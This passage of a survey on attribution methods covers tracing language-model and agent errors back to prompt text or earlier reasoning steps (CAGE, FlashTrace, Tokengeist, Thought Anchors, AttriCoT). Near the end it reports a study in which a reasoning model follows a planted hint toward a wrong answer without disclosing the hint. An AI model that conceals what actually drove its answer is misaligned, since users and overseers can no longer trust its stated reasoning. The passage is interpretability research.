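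*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) traces an agent's action to an earlier step by combining gradient scores with a measure of how relevant each piece of text is to the question. Its results imply that this method found the right source in 41.6% of 257 cases where a failure spread from one step to another, compared with 22.2% for the strongest competing method. The paper suggests that the method still misses most sources because neither signal records when a piece of information first began to affect the agent's behaviour. In a long transcript, the same file name may appear in twenty places, and a high score on the latest copy doesn't identify the step that introduced the mistake.

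### Errors in generated code

Researchers have studied similar questions in code models for longer, and their results suggest that findings from small models may not apply to large ones. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) masked words in task descriptions to measure which ones influenced each model. Two of its authors then checked whether these patterns could explain the models' errors, for example because a model had linked a word to the wrong element of the code. The patterns could explain many errors by weaker models such as CodeGen-2.7B but only three by GPT-4. GPT-4's attention also differed from that of human programmers, but this difference rarely explained its mistakes.

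GPT-4 is old but far more capable than Qwen3-0.6B, on which Tan and colleagues based most of their explanations. If stronger models overlook words less often, heatmaps will explain a smaller share of their remaining errors. The MATH results fit this concern, since those errors depend on calculation and were the hardest to explain.

*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) suggests a possible reason why models neglect the prompt. In five code models, the share of attention on the original prompt fell as the models wrote more code. Some decline is unavoidable. If every token received equal attention, a 100-token prompt would get half of the total after 100 tokens of code and a fifth after 400. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the prompt has lost its influence on any particular choice.

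Two other studies use checks that would strengthen the benchmark study. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024), four of the authors proposed reasons for incorrect code, such as a misleading function name or a requirement that is easy to overlook because of its position. They accepted a reason only if the model's new code passed every test. This standard is much stricter than getting the model to change one wrong token, and EvalPlus already includes the tests needed to apply it.

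Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, tested whether attribution gives low scores to text that doesn't affect the model's output. They inserted irrelevant text into programming prompts and kept the cases in which the output stayed the same. Their method, FeatureSHAP, estimates Shapley values for whole requirements instead of single tokens, and it gave the inserted text negligible scores. The test favored FeatureSHAP, which works by deleting parts of the prompt and comparing outputs, because the researchers had selected text whose presence made no difference. The same test on AttnLRP would be more informative. Vitale and colleagues also point out that a low score for a requirement doesn't by itself indicate an error, because the model may have met the requirement even if the prompt had left it out.

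### Replication and acknowledged limits

There seems to be no independent replication of the benchmark study and no published exchange with critics. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI* makes the software freely available, with notebooks for all four benchmarks but no prompts, transcripts or other data. Anyone repeating the work would have to produce new failures and choose new pairs of tokens, so they couldn't check the original labels directly.

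Tan and colleagues describe contrastive attribution as informative in some cases but not universally applicable. They say their contribution is the procedure, which would work with any faithful attribution method. They acknowledge that the procedure required manual analysis and that hidden states are too coarse a unit for many mathematical errors. They also note that a single pair of tokens can't represent a failure that builds up over several steps, and propose comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead.

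## Long answers and reasoning chains

Explaining one token may be enough for a stray comma, but many wrong answers follow from a mistake much earlier in the model's own text. Suppose the only help page in the shop chatbot's prompt gives the old 30-day return limit instead of 14, and a customer asks whether she can still return a coat she bought 20 days ago. The chatbot writes "The limit is 30 days" and then "so you can still return it". When it writes "can", its input includes its own sentence about the limit, so it may no longer depend on the help page. An attribution for "can" could then give most of the credit to that sentence without showing that the 30 came from the help page.

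### Adding up the paths

Suppose the help page has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and an influence of 0.8 on the chatbot's sentence about the limit, and that sentence has an influence of 0.5 on the answer. The page's influence through the sentence is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its total influence is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

| Part of the prompt | Direct influence | Through the chatbot's sentence | Total |
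|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 |

With direct influence alone, the rest of the prompt looks four times as important as the page. With both routes, they are equal.

The 0.1 is the estimated effect of correcting the page if the chatbot's sentence stays in place, and the 0.5 is the estimated effect if the chatbot starts its answer again, as it would after someone repaired the prompt. The 0.5 is only a rough guide, because multiplying influences treats the model as linear. In this example, correcting the page would probably change the sentence to "14 days" and reverse the answer completely.

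Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how badly direct attribution does on reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B find several facts scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly both directly and after writing out its reasoning. When they used AttnLRP to explain the answer, the reasoning's share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer.

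They also ranked only the input tokens. The top 10% contained 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would average 10%, so on this measure AttnLRP was no better than chance when the model reasoned. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP on agent transcripts with thinking mode on, so their heatmaps may understate the influence of early messages.

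### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to add up these paths automatically. They call its diagram an attribution graph, but the nodes are pieces of text rather than hidden states. An existing attribution method first scores how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it. Let $T_{ij}$ be the score of piece $j$ for its influence on piece $i$. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest, so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1:

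$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},\,0)}$$

Influence can only run forwards, from earlier text to later text. The total influence over all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ the paths through one intermediate piece, $A^3$ the paths through two, and so on. In the coat example, this gives the totals in the table above.

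Without the two constraints, scores can explode or flip sign as they pass along the graph. Walker and Ewetz tested the effect of the constraints with Qwen3-8B on MorehopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On a masking measure where lower is better, CAGE scored 0.186 with both constraints and 0.214 without them when the base method replaced one sentence at a time. The constraints made almost no difference when the base method combined attention and integrated gradients.

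Both constraints cause problems when explaining errors. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-ELLM also does, hides any instruction that discouraged the mistake. It also hides words that contributed indirectly, by suppressing a step that would have suppressed the error. Because the influences always add up to 1, CAGE attributes the whole answer to the prompt even when the prompt had little to do with the mistake. When Qwen3-0.6B miscalculated $1.0175^{20}$, the prompt contained nothing wrong, but CAGE would still divide a total of 1 among the prompt's sentences.

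### What the CAGE tests show

Walker and Ewetz used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and five base methods. They compared CAGE with adding up only the direct influences from the same base method. Besides MorehopQA, they used two datasets of their own:

- **Facts:** The prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for three of them. The researchers explain two of the three.
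- **Math:** The prompts are short word problems, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.

The masking tests replaced the highest-scored prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, one after another, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The coverage test checked whether the scores were spread over all the real sentences of a word problem.

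| Test | Models | CAGE did better | Average gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, MorehopQA and Facts | The two 8B models | 40 of 40 | 11 |
| Masking, MorehopQA and Facts | The two smaller models | 40 of 40 | 11 |
| Masking, Math | All four | 40 of 40 | 16 |
| Coverage, Math | All four | 17 of 20 | 40 |

The consistency is impressive, but the 40 comparisons in each row reuse the same examples, and CAGE won some comparisons by only 0.001. Its gains were generally larger for base methods that replace whole sentences than for integrated gradients.

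The 40% average gain that Walker and Ewetz report comes from coverage, the weaker test. A sentence counts as covered only if its share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal share. In a problem with three real sentences, that means between 17% and 50% each. If the model got the problem wrong because it neglected one of the three, a faithful explanation would give that sentence a low score and lose points on coverage. Walker and Ewetz don't report results for right and wrong answers separately.

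The masking results are better evidence that CAGE finds prompt sentences on which the output depends, but they don't test the paths. If all of the outdated page's influence of 0.5 were direct, its total and its masking result wouldn't change. Testing the path requires changing the intermediate sentence and seeing whether the answer changes. The masking tests also measure only the probability of text the model has already written. Given the masked prompt, the model might have reasoned differently and still reached the same answer.

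Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. So CAGE's scores can at best be faithful in the predictive sense.

### Making long explanations affordable

CAGE needs the influences on every generated piece of text, not only on the answer. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain a single output of 5,000 tokens. Their own method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens at once. In attention, the contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is a vector $v_j$ multiplied by an attention weight $a_{ij}$. Since $v_j$ doesn't depend on $i$, the contribution to a whole span $S$ is

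$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

If three answer tokens give a prompt token weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, FlashTrace multiplies $v_j$ by 0.6 once instead of doing three calculations. It then works backwards in hops. The first hop explains the answer, and the scores it gives the reasoning become the weights for the next hop, which explains that reasoning. Each hop takes about as much computation as one forward pass of the model. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace was over 130 times as fast as existing methods, and that even one extra hop made the attributions more faithful.

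FlashTrace is fast, but it gives a weaker kind of score. Its scores are never negative, and they measure how much of a token's content reaches the answer, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from the token's causal effect. FlashTrace also builds on information flow routes, which did poorly in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. That result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute FlashTrace, because the benchmark tested internal parts of models rather than input tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) takes the idea of summing direct and indirect influence and extends it to models that reason about images.

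Tracing influence from message to message may be enough for agents. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline's agent that tells a customer her travel insurance will pay a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives its highest score to the previous message, a tool result that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention whether she qualifies. Tokengeist picks the highest-scoring earlier messages, up to three, and repeats the process on each one that the agent wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it jumps to the agent's request for that result. It stops at messages from the user or the system.

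Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations. Ordinary attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. But the answer key lists the messages that contained the relevant information, whether or not the agent used them. Language models wrote the key, and people checked only a sample of it. In one of the two sets of conversations, the agent was GPT-4.1, but the attribution scores came from smaller open models reading the transcript.

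The benchmark does include wrong values and invented claims, which makes it unusual. Pan and colleagues' experiment with AttnLRP used only correct answers.

### Resampling a step

A more direct way to test whether a reasoning step mattered is to have the model write something else in its place. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten competition maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each.

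To measure how important each sentence in a solution was, researchers cut the solution off just before that sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those the model reached when the original sentence stayed in place. A sentence is important if the two distributions of answers differ a lot.

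In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. In the solution that Bogdan and colleagues examined, the chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model worked toward 20. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, did not detect this sentence's importance because the calculation that depended on it had not yet been done.

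Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally affected the answer more than calculations did. Calculations often follow from a plan, so the model would probably have made them anyway. This suggests that, in debugging, the sentence containing the visible error isn't always the best one to change.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so explaining one solution with 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens. The results can also mislead when the model can reach the same idea another way. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often restate a removed sentence's content later, so they kept resampling until the content did not return. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences generally affected a model's decisions much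 less than inserting sentences the model had produced itself in that context. A step may therefore be important even if correcting it by hand changes nothing.

### Scoring sentences more cheaply

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, which measures the effect of each sentence without generating new text. It deletes one sentence of the prompt or the reasoning at a time and measures how the probability of every later sentence changes. One run gives the effects on all the later sentences, so a solution with 144 sentences needs about 150 runs, or roughly 600,000 input tokens.

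Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to a sentence, and with asking language models to rank the sentences. They deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured how much less likely the explained sentence became. On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231 for one 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 196 for blocking attention and 136 for the best ranking by a language model. It did better in almost every comparison across four models and five datasets. The test favours AttriCoT, though, because it measures nearly the same thing AttriCoT uses to compute its scores.

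AttriCoT's scores, like other leave-one-out scores, can miss the influence of repeated facts, which are common in reasoning. In its solution to the hexadecimal problem, the model calculates in sentence 32 that the number is 419,430 and confirms this in sentence 59. Both sentences could get low scores for their influence on the conclusion. Wei and colleagues leave comparing correct and incorrect answers to future work.

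Neither method suits a closed model that returns only text and hides its reasoning. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They collect prompts and responses from the closed model and train a second network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. They then use that network to train a third, which marks the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response. Unlike MExGen, their method doesn't have to query the closed model again for each explanation.

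Rezaee and colleagues call this method observational rather than causal. This seriously limits its use for explaining errors, because the networks learn which prompts and responses usually go together, and an error may be a case where the model departed from its usual behaviour. If a chatbot overlooked the sentence that should have determined its answer, the method might still mark that sentence because it normally would have mattered.

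### Errors that build up

All of these methods work best when a single step causes the error, but some errors have no such step. Suppose a model calculates $1.0175^{20}$ by repeated squaring and rounds each result to two decimal places. It gets 1.04 for the 2nd power, 1.08 for the 4th, 1.17 for the 8th and 1.37 for the 16th. It then multiplies the 16th power by the 4th and answers 1.48. The correct answer is 1.41.

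Every line is correctly rounded, so a search for the first wrong token has nothing clear to find, and neither does a classifier that looks for faulty steps in the model's internal graphs. Correcting one rounding at a time doesn't help either:

| Result left unrounded | Final answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.48 |
| 2nd power | 1.39 |
| 4th power | 1.48 |
| 8th power | 1.47 |
| 16th power | 1.48 |

Leaving the second power unrounded has the largest effect, but the answer is then wrong in the other direction. The useful explanation is that the model rounded to two decimal places at every stage. If it wrote this rule in a plan, resampling that sentence could reveal its importance. Otherwise, no single sentence contains the cause, and the explanation has to describe a pattern across the steps.

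Macar and colleagues studied a real case of this kind. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They selected 40 solutions in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of each solution into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish the solution 100 times, and repeated this with progressively longer beginnings.

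The more of the hinted reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers chose questions on which the hint worked, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are.

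A heatmap for the final answer letter would probably highlight the last few sentences of the reasoning. A better explanation would identify the hint as the cause and show how the chance of the wrong answer rose during the reasoning. This rise also matters for repairing the error. The copied reasoning kept its effect after the hint was gone, so deleting the hint halfway through a solution would leave the bias already built up in the text.

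Other errors may occur when a reasoning step fails to use information from earlier steps. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that repairing the flow of information between steps made several reasoning models more accurate on maths, science and coding without retraining. An explanation of such an error would have to identify the failed connection, since each step may look sound on its own.

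Patterns such as early rounding are easier to spot across many failures than in one. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses a language model to compare wrong solutions with reference solutions and group the differences into recurring failure modes. To measure how much each mode matters, the method adds it to problems the model had solved, removes it from problems the model had failed, and calculates Shapley values from the change in accuracy. This tests the proposed causes by intervention, but the scores describe a class of problems, so a developer with one wrong answer would still have to remove the suspected cause from that problem and run the model again.
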